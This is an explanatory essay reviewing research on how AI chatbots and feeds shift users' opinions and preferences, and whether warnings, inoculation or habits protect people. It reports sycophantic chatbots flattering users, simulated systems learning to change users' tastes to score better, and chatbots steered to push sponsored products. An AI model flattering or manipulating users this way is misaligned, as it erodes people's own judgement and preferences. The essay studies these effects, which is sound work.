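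People also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "free from bias", but people who had talked to the critical version said the same about as often. The two versions had opposite instructions, and neither was meant to weigh up both sides. The similar rates are strong evidence that users can tell little about a chatbot's advice from how fair it feels.

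The experiments are less informative about how much harm flattery does. The critical version had to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", and no group had an even-handed adviser or went without one. Some of the one-point gap may come from the critic making people feel worse about themselves. The researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some users may well have been in the right.

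The harshness of the critic may also explain why the results conflict with those of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which people rated an extra-flattering chatbot slightly lower, if anything, than a standard one. People can prefer approval to condemnation without wanting more flattery than chatbots already give. Cheng and colleagues checked that commercial models took the user's side about as often as their flattering version did, so the flattery in the experiment was not exaggerated. The effect of such flattery on how people see a quarrel would count as drift in everyday use.

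Familiarity with AI offered no detectable protection. However, the researchers measured familiarity by counting how many AI models people had heard of, which is a weak indicator of whether someone understands sycophancy. They suggest disclaimers or literacy lessons modelled on inoculation, but did not test either.

### Four conditions for correcting an influence

Psychologists were studying this problem long before people had chatbots. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed research on *mental contamination*, their term for unwanted judgements, feelings or behaviour that result from mental processes people are unaware of or can't control. They argued that people can correct for such an influence only if four conditions hold:

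1. They know that the influence is there.
2. They want to correct for it.
3. They know its direction and size.
4. They are able to adjust their response.

A warning mainly helps with the first condition, which may be why warnings have uneven results. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Bet On It's *Overcoming Bias*, report that awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have recently been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. When they realise that the idea came from something irrelevant, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

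The third condition can be put as simple arithmetic. If an influence moves someone's opinion by *b* and they correct by *k*, what remains is:

$$\text{remaining influence} = b - k$$

A warning could bring the average shift in users' opinions to zero without restoring anyone's original opinion. Suppose autocomplete has moved each user by 0.5 points. A correction of 0.1 leaves most of the influence in place, and a correction of 0.8 puts the user 0.3 points on the other side of their original opinion. If half the users corrected by a full point and the rest did nothing, the average shift would be zero, but every user would still be 0.5 points from where they started.

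The experiments did not measure which of the four conditions failed for autocomplete users, but each leaves room for a warning to fall short.

Users have to know both that the suggestions are slanted and that the slant has affected them. People can accept the first and still deny the second. Requarth describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing a manipulated asking price. The price influenced the agents as much as it influenced students, but the students tended to admit it, while the agents mostly insisted they had relied on their professional judgement.

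Users may not want to correct for an influence. The argument about cruel and unusual punishment is a real one, and a user who found it convincing may feel better informed and see nothing to undo. Others may not think a correction is worth the trouble. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* found that people let sources with 50% reliability, no better than a coin toss, sway their choices. They could accurately report that the influence grew as more of these sources agreed with them, but they remained biased. The bias did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have had little reason to resist it.

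According to Naaman, the warning told people that the AI would be biased, but not which way or by how much. An attentive user could work out the direction from the suggestions, and Orchinik and Rand found no detectable benefit from naming it. The size of the effect on a user's opinions is much harder to know. The researchers could measure it only with a control group or a record of people's opinions from weeks earlier, and even then they had only an average. Any one user might have moved by two points or not at all. Williams-Ceci thinks a tool that flags slanted suggestions as they appear may be necessary. Such a tool would help with timing and direction, but users would still have to guess the size.

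People may fail to adjust for an influence even when they know about it and which way it pushes them. In 1997, B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them, and repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. According to Requarth, these players still felt better about themselves, and rated both their own performance and the computer more highly, than players who received generic feedback.

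How autocomplete users could guard against a shift in their opinions depends on why it happens, and Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may treat their own essay as evidence of what they think. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. If the last explanation is right, listing arguments for the other side before settling on an opinion might help. If people infer their views from the essay, rewriting it without the assistant might work better.

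Naaman has a simpler habit of writing down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help. By comparing his later opinion with these notes, he could see how far it had moved and in which direction, even if he hadn't noticed any influence at the time. Participants in the second autocomplete experiment had also recorded their opinions, weeks in advance, and still shifted. A useful next experiment would show half the participants their earlier answers before asking again, and let them decide whether they had changed their minds for good reasons.

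## Slow change in preferences over months and years

People can detect a shift in opinion during a writing session by comparing their views afterwards with notes they made beforehand. A taste that changes over hundreds of conversations is harder to check this way, because there is no clear before and after and each conversation may change it only slightly.

### How a system can move tastes without anyone aiming it

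A news app's predictions of which stories people will click on can improve because the app learns more about its readers or because the readers become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how the second can happen. Inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience with more predictable tastes, or they may change what individual readers want to click on. Either way, the app's predictions improve, even though nobody programmed it to change its audience.

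Training can affect whether a program takes advantage of this. Krueger and colleagues trained a program to predict two numbers. The best guess for each was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict later. With ordinary training, the program made the intended guesses. When the researchers instead trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs often learned to make the task easier.

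In a simulated news feed, the same training method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. This shows that a company could speed up drift by adopting a new training method, without changing the goal it sets. It isn't evidence that real feeds change people, because that effect was built into the simulation. One remedy was to move the programs between groups of users, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This solved the problem in the number task but worked poorly in the simulated feed.

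Carroll and colleagues show why changing people can pay. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, showing him such material scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, because by then it has converted him. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after *n* steps is:

$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

If a system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step, converting him lowers the total over one step, leaves it unchanged over two and raises it over three or more. Such a system will therefore do best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

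Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably stop it from steering users. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Chatbots trained on human ratings have a related problem, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement.

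Users' preferences can also drift when a system has no incentive to change them, as when a chatbot keeps naming the same hotel chains. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a system's incentive to change preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them.

### A change too slow to notice

In this example with invented numbers, a traveller's liking for large hotel chains is scored out of 100 and rises by 0.2 points a week. The traveller notices only differences of at least 5 points.

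| Comparison | Gap | Does the traveller notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Any week with the week before | 0.2 | No |
| Week 26 with a written record from the start | 5.2 | Yes |
| Week 52 with the same record | 10.4 | Yes |

Comparing each week with the last never reveals the change, however long it continues. The written record works because it stays where it was.

Real ratings also vary with mood. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 4.2, almost as large as the 5.2-point change. Averaging four ratings from different days at the start and four at the end would cut this to about 2.1. Recording a specific choice, such as whether the traveller would pay £20 more for a family-run hotel, would also help, because "7 out of 10" may not mean the same thing six months later.

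*PRISM-X* (2026) made such a comparison over nearly two years. In November 2023, participants wrote down how they wanted AI to behave. When shown these statements again in September 2025, 92.0% agreed that they still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. This is mildly reassuring, but it is easy to agree with a broad statement in one's own words. Asking people to write a new statement before showing them the old one would be a stricter test. The statements were also about AI's behaviour, so they could have missed changes in other preferences, such as tastes in hotels or politics.

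Software could keep the record for people. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that detects important conversations with a chatbot and asks users to evaluate the replies again later. So far, eight people have tried it for two weeks.

### Conversations that people rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of unhealthy influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models check each conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

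Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst cases, the chatbot declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

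The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings were above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, since users can't mark down a conversation for misleading them while they still hold the false belief.

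A company that trained a chatbot directly on such ratings might therefore reward the riskier replies. To check this, Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite unhealthy replies and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of unhealthy replies by much.

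Between late 2024 and late 2025, the risks became more common in the rated conversations, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. One possible reason is that people had fewer simple failures to complain about as models improved, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those they rated. The study shows where preferences might be changing and why ratings may not reveal it, but it doesn't measure a change in anyone's preferences, because it examined each conversation separately and did not follow users over time.

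### Weeks of talking to a chatbot

Randomised experiments come closer to measuring such a change. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. (The "steering" in the title refers to adjusting the model's internal activity, which is how the researchers made some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.)

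In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to a cold one. They wanted the chatbot more even though they enjoyed it less, and the month of warm conversation had no detectable benefit for their emotional or social health.

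In a separate experiment with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. Repeated conversations therefore seem to matter, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

The researchers chose how warm each version was, but a company could produce the same change in preferences by accident if it made its chatbot warmer to earn better ratings. On a scale where −1 is the coldest version and 1 the warmest, attachment peaked at about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28.

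Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to AI also made this choice more common among people who had originally asked for a human.

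Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is among the clearest evidence of drift, because they used an ordinary chatbot and the change built up over the month.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports a three-week experiment. Participants discussed their lives every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no AI. The main result, given in the title, suggests that flattery can change how people feel about their friends and partners as well as about the chatbot.

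Some changes in preferences fade almost at once. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 Americans worked through a decision, some of them with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had no instructions to promote any values, yet all three led people to give more weight to personal concerns. The shift had receded by the next task, but such a shift could still affect decisions people make during the conversation.

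### Changing what people see in their feeds

Social media feeds have selected content for people for much longer than chatbots have. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The analysis covered 4,965 people, who used their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

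Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it.

The accounts people followed may explain this asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If so, a temporary influence can have lasting effects when it leads people to change what they will see later. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for some people and then off again.

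It is unclear whether this was steering or drift, because the experiment did not establish why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that the algorithm's effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite evidence that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. Party loyalties did not change, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift.

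Two other experiments changed users' feeds to test whether this affected hostility between Democrats and Republicans. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down the feeds of some X users for a week. These users became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Another group, who saw more of these posts, became 2.5 degrees colder. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

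Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative feeds with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the new feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees.

If the change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 55 degrees after six months. The two experiments used different feeds and slightly different measures, but the contrast suggests that such effects soon level off. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm chatbots made people see AI as more of a friend within the first week, and that the difference then stayed about the same. The steady rise in the hotel example may therefore exaggerate how much a taste would change in a year.

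Experiments on individuals can miss changes that spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that even a chronological feed contains posts that other users found through the algorithm and shared. If everyone's taste drifts together, the control group drifts too, and the comparison understates the change.

The experiments also differ in how much they reveal about whether a change lasts:

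| Study | Exposure | Last measurement | Evidence of lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | One conversation | The next task | None; the shift had receded |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | End of the four weeks | Built up with use; no later check |
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days | After the 28 days | Present after a month; no later check |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | The day after | Lasted at least a day |
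| Stray and colleagues | Up to six months | While the new feeds were running | Small change during long exposure |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | End of the seven weeks | Indirect; switching off did not reverse views |

None of them shows that a preference changed by repeated exposure stays changed months after the exposure stops. That may matter less for the many users who have no plans to stop using AI.

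### Can training slow drift?

Komissarov's proposal is untested, and Komissarov knew of no earlier attempt to inoculate people against distortion by AI. None of the chatbot trials above taught people to resist a change in their preferences, so they don't show whether inoculation would slow drift. Komissarov also concedes that the course deals more with what people do wrong with AI than with how they relate to it emotionally, where Kirk and Shi and their colleagues found changes.

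A direct test could randomly assign regular chatbot users to receive inoculation, keep a written record of their preferences, do both or do neither. It would need to last at least six months and include people who agreed to stop using chatbots, to show how much preferences change without them. Researchers would also have to check whether inoculation prevented welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones.

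Body ideals in the media are a useful comparison. A magazine editor who prints retouched photographs may only want an attractive page, but years of such pages can change what readers want to look like. The two main defences are labels that identify retouched images and school lessons on how the media create these ideals. Labels have generally done little to protect how viewers feel about their bodies. Lessons have worked better, though their effects are usually small.

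AI resembles retouched photographs in that both influence people through many small exposures and change their standards rather than their beliefs about facts. People can know that a photograph is retouched and still want to look like it, and users who know that a chatbot tends to flatter may likewise prefer its company.

Success with body-image lessons would be only weak evidence that similar lessons could slow drift caused by AI. A teacher can tell pupils which way beauty ideals are likely to push them and show them typical pictures, but AI drift may have no known direction and may differ between users. Pupils can also discuss the same advertisement in class, whereas chatbot conversations are private and each one is different.

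### Judging a change by changed standards

A traveller who reads the record a year later may decide that their earlier self was being fussy. They would be judging the change in their preferences by the tastes that change had given them, like Alice, whose AI assistant left her content with eating badly.

Regret is an unreliable warning sign for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

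Trusting the earlier self causes different problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who has unhealthy habits of thought and uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. The chatbot would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his ambition would make him miserable.

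A cautious rule would allow a system to influence people only if every version of them would consider the result at least as good as having no system at all. Carroll and colleagues find that this rule can exclude almost every policy, and in Bob's case it allows only doing nothing. A therapist or teacher who followed it strictly might also have to do nothing, since their work often aims to change what someone wants.

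Many changes in preferences are welcome. Some participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments had expected little emotional support from AI and thought more highly of it after trying it. They may simply have learned something. Krueger and colleagues note that people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

The traveller could also write down at the start which changes they would welcome. Someone might hope to become more adventurous about food but not want to stop phoning friends for advice. The list shouldn't bind them, because they may have been wrong when they wrote it. But if they find a year later that they have stopped phoning their friends, the list gives them a reason to ask how that happened before deciding they prefer it that way.

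## Must people recognise influence as persuasion to resist it?

The traveller's list could help even if nobody ever tried to change the traveller's mind. Inoculation and most literacy lessons teach people to spot manipulation, which may be of little use when there is no manipulator. As an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. Inoculation and most literacy training work only by getting people to identify an attempt to influence them.
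2. People can identify an attempt only if the influence reaches them in a form they can recognise as one.
3. Drift never reaches them in that form.
4. So inoculation and most literacy training do not protect people against drift.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends on the words "only" and "never". If training also works in some other way, or if some drift is recognisable, training might still offer some protection.

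### Why recognition seems to matter

People learn about persuasion by experiencing it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes that consumers use what they know about sellers' goals and tactics to decide how to respond. This knowledge grows through a "change of meaning". A customer may take a shop assistant's compliment as friendliness until they learn that the assistant compliments everyone who tries on a coat. After that, the customer hears the compliment as a sales tactic and can discount it.

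If this is right, influence should work better when people don't see it as persuasion. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested this with an influence that few people would suspect. Simply asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it. The researchers asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth or eat fatty foods in the coming week. Some questions named a sponsor, either a medical or dental association or an invented trade group with something to sell. A week later, 205 students reported how often they had done each:

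| Question | Times flossed | Times ate fatty foods |
|---|---|---|
| None on this subject | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| No sponsor named | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Medical or dental association | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Trade group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The question changed behaviour when the sponsor did not stand to profit. When the sponsor was a trade group, the effect on fatty foods was no longer detectable, and students who were asked about flossing flossed less than those who were not.

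Suspicion protected people only when they could concentrate. In another experiment, students answered a question about fatty foods from an organic growers' group and later chose between chocolate chip cookies and rice cakes. Choosing the cookies meant resisting the question's influence. Among students who could give the question their full attention, 78% chose the cookies, close to the 83% among students who had answered an unrelated question. Among those who had to count their own blinks while answering, 40% chose the cookies. The flossing figures are rough, since students who got no initial question about flossing reported doing it 6.41 times a week in one experiment and 2.66 in the next. The snack experiment is more reliable because an assistant recorded what people took.

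Research on *forewarning*, which means telling people that a persuasive message is coming, also suggests that recognition helps. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 studies and found that warned people moved less towards the message than unwarned people did (d = 0.38). In three studies that distracted people between the warning and the message, the warning had no detectable benefit, which suggests that warnings work by prompting people to think of objections. However, warned people still ended up closer to the message's position than people who never received the message.

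The benefit of warnings also depended on whether the topic affected people personally. In six experiments that varied this, warnings had a large effect when it did (d = 0.92) and almost none when it did not (d = 0.01). A warning might therefore do little for someone choosing running shoes, and drift may consist largely of choices that matter this little to people.

Warnings can have the opposite effect before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, people had moved towards the position they expected to hear (d = 0.37), especially when they expected it from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift was temporary and largely disappeared when researchers cancelled the message. Still, it is a reason for warnings about AI to ask people to think about the topic instead of emphasising how hard chatbots are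 to resist.

### Resisting without noticing

The barking dog in AI Watchdog made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot, although they did not flag more of its manipulative replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who did better on a misinformation test flagged more of these replies but followed the chatbot about as often. Both results count against the claim that people must identify influence themselves to resist it.

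In that experiment, though, a program identified the influence for them. Software can detect influence on people's behalf, but it needs recognisable patterns as much as a person does.

Routine habits are a better counterexample because they require no detection. Naaman, for example, writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. In Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, he explains that this way he at least knows the seed of the idea is his. The habit works the same way whether or not the AI system is slanted.

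Researchers have tested something close to this habit by making people commit to a judgement before they see an AI system's recommendation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which measures of this kind reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations did. But they also cite a 373-participant experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

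Committing to an answer before consulting an AI may protect that decision without protecting the person's judgement over time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, even the answers people gave before seeing the network's answers became more biased. Someone who writes a new note before every conversation could drift in the same way, unless they also compare each new note with an early one.

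The evidence for other habits is thinner:

| Habit | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's | Experiments on single decisions, with mixed results |
| Writing down one's thoughts before asking AI for help | No direct test of the habit as a defence |
| Looking up a source or claim every time | Lessons in how to do it, but not whether people keep doing it when nothing seems wrong |
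| Asking what is wrong with a plan before asking whether it is good | Only an anecdote about one student |
| Comparing current preferences with an old record | A browser tool that eight people tried for two weeks, with no test of protection |

These habits show that training need not depend on detection. They are a small part of what most courses teach now, and nobody has shown that they slow drift, but courses could teach more of them.

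### Distrusting the source in general

People could avoid having to recognise each attempt by trusting everything from a chatbot a little less. The drawback is that they would also lose good advice. Suppose that a share *g* of a chatbot's suggestions are good, that following a good one gains the user *V*, and that following a bad one costs *L*. If the user can't tell them apart, rejecting more suggestions pays only when:

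$$(1-g)\,L > g\,V \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{L}{V} > \frac{g}{1-g}$$

If 90% of the suggestions are good, rejecting some at random saves money only when a bad one costs more than nine times what a good one is worth. If a good hotel suggestion saves the user £15 and a bad one costs £40, someone who rejects 20 out of 100 at random avoids two bad ones, saving £80, but gives up 18 good ones worth £270. With financial advice, where a bad suggestion might cost £5,000 and a good one might be worth £100, the same distrust avoids £10,000 in losses and gives up £1,800 in gains. General distrust therefore makes sense for high-stakes decisions, and Komissarov's traffic-light system works the same way.

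In practice, people may resist too much or too little when they distrust a source. The students who flossed less because a trade group had asked about it gave up something that was good for them. Spearing and colleagues found the opposite problem when discrediting AI lowered people's trust without reducing the influence of a misleading article.

Distrust is even less useful against drift. Every hotel recommendation may be good, leaving no bad advice to avoid. If the traveller in the earlier example discounted every recommendation by a fifth, their liking for large chains might rise by 0.16 points a week instead of 0.2, which would delay the change but not prevent it.

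Teaching is more promising because it can make an innocent-looking influence recognisable. In their last experiment, Williams and colleagues had some of 108 students read a summary of research on how asking people about their intentions affects their behaviour. They then asked these students how likely they were to join Teach for America, a programme that places graduates in schools. Knowing about the effect weakened it, although the question looked as innocent as before.

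However, that lesson described the exact influence that followed in the same session. Teachers could describe drift that exactly only once someone had worked out how it operates. Drift may also move different users in different directions, so a lesson for a whole class could not specify the direction.

### Drift that people can name

Some drift takes a recognisable form, through acts that are easy to describe. Flattery is the clearest case, and a lesson can describe it in advance, as the inoculation about opening a café does.

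But people who can define flattery may still miss it when the chatbot is praising them. Users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called flattering replies fair, and people seldom flagged flattery in AI Watchdog. Forewarning research offers limited reassurance, because its main results concern messages that argue against people's views. A flattering chatbot agrees with the user, so even after a warning, the user may have less reason to think of objections.

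Other drift involves no act that a user could identify as persuasion. A list of three American hotels, for example, may contain no praise, pressure or false claim. The slant appears only across many answers, so no lesson could teach a user to see it in a single reply. Rienecker and colleagues needed more than 2,000 questions to measure it.

The original argument is therefore too strong, but a weaker version still holds. Current training probably gives people little protection against drift that shows only as a pattern across many conversations. It might help more with flattery, but this has not been tested.

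### Recognition without resistance

People may recognise an influence without resisting it. In the shopping experiment with two Murakami novels, many people correctly named the book the assistant was promoting and chose it anyway.

Recognising persuasion can even make it more credible. *Beyond Skepticism* reports this as a new effect, based on four studies of people using their persuasion knowledge. It contradicts the usual assumption that such knowledge makes people sceptical. A customer who recognises a free trial as a sales tactic, for example, may also reason that a company with a poor product would be unlikely to offer one.

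People may also think that a tactic works only on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to tell advertisements that used genuine authorities from those that used fake ones. The lesson made the honest advertisements more persuasive and the deceptive ones less so, which suggests that it improved students' judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. The effect carried over to new advertisements that students saw later, outside the laboratory.

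In their final experiment, the researchers compared telling students that they could be fooled with showing them. Some students judged an advertisement and then learned that, if they had found it convincing, a fake expert had fooled them. These students resisted later deceptive advertisements the most, and much more than students who were simply told that they could be fooled.

A course on AI could copy this by letting a chatbot steer students towards a purchase and then revealing its instructions. Drift would be harder to demonstrate, because even if the views of a thousand users shifted on average, each user could assume they were an exception. A dated record of someone's earlier opinions would be more convincing, though it would not show that AI had caused the change.

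Most people dislike finding out that they have been fooled, which gives them a reason to resist next time, but users who enjoy a chatbot's influence may not have that reason. In Friestad and Wright's model, people use their knowledge of persuasion to pursue their own goals, which might include keeping a warm and flattering companion. After a month with a warm chatbot, people in Kirk and colleagues' trial were more inclined to seek AI companionship. They might fully understand a lesson about this effect and still want that companionship just as much. It is hard to say whether the lesson would then have failed, because they may have made an informed choice, or the chatbot may have shaped the preferences they use to judge its influence.

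### Protection in the four cases

The evidence supports different protection depending on whether someone chose the direction of the influence and whether the person notices it:

| | The person notices | The person does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering** | Warnings and explanations of tactics can reduce persuasion, but people who notice a sales pitch often still follow it | Live alerts can change choices without more flagging, but a short warning did not protect users of slanted autocomplete |
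| **Drift** | Knowing about an effect may weaken it, as with questions about intentions; no trial has tested this over months of using AI | No individual defence has been shown to work; old records and routine habits are the best candidates |

Someone who notices a sales pitch needs a reason or a means to resist it, while someone who doesn't needs an alert or a routine habit of checking.

Individuals can seldom be the first to discover drift. A speaker may notice themselves saying "delve", but researchers had to count words in hundreds of thousands of podcast episodes to show that speech in general had changed. Once researchers have found such a pattern, users can look for it in their own behaviour and decide whether they mind. Users' ability to defend themselves by noticing drift therefore depends partly on institutions that can measure it.

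### Individual skills or changes to the system

Behavioural scientists also disagree more broadly about how much to expect of individuals. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue against a view they had long held, that governments can tackle many social problems cheaply by changing how individuals behave rather than the system around them. They call the results of such measures "disappointingly modest". Their more serious objection is that focusing on individuals (the "i-frame") draws attention and support away from systemic measures such as regulation and taxation (the "s-frame"), and that companies opposed to regulation encourage this focus.

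Some experimental evidence supports them. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* that people supported a carbon tax less when researchers introduced a milder measure that enrolled households in green energy by default.

The same could happen with AI. If schools and advertisers promise to teach people to resist manipulative chatbots, politicians may feel less pressure to stop companies from making them. Google's Jigsaw has paid for prebunking research and advertising, and training costs a technology company much less than giving up a profitable product. That is a reason to ask what else the company is doing, though the training may still be useful.

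Changing the system can also be far more effective than warning users. In the bookshop experiment, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 34 percentage points lower when the chatbot had neutral instructions, but less than six points lower with labels and a warning. A company can change the chatbot's instructions for every user at once, including those who would never take a course.

The first argument for individual skills is that institutions sometimes fail. The company that could remove the persuasive instructions may be the one that wrote them, and a government may itself be using chatbots for propaganda. People can also run open-weight models with whatever instructions they like, because the makers have published the files needed to use them. Regulation may come late or apply only within one country, but people who habitually check claims can keep doing so when they switch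 chatbots or move abroad.

Drift is another reason to keep individuals involved. A regulator that tried to restore people's earlier tastes would have to choose which tastes they ought to have, and that would itself be steering. Companies can reduce flattery or recommend a wider range of hotels without making that choice. But users still need a way to judge whether they welcome a change in their own preferences, and a record of their earlier preferences may help them more than a regulator could.

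Individual and systemic defences often depend on each other. A one-paragraph warning relies on the user's judgement, but someone has to put it in the chat window, and a law could require companies to do so. Users who recognise manipulation can report it to a regulator, which may otherwise be unable to see private conversations.

Campaigns that teach people to resist AI need not reduce support for systemic measures. In Hagmann and colleagues' experiments, support for the carbon tax no longer fell when people learned how little the green energy default would achieve. The campaigns could likewise publish the size of their effects, so that people don't assume a small gain has solved the problem.
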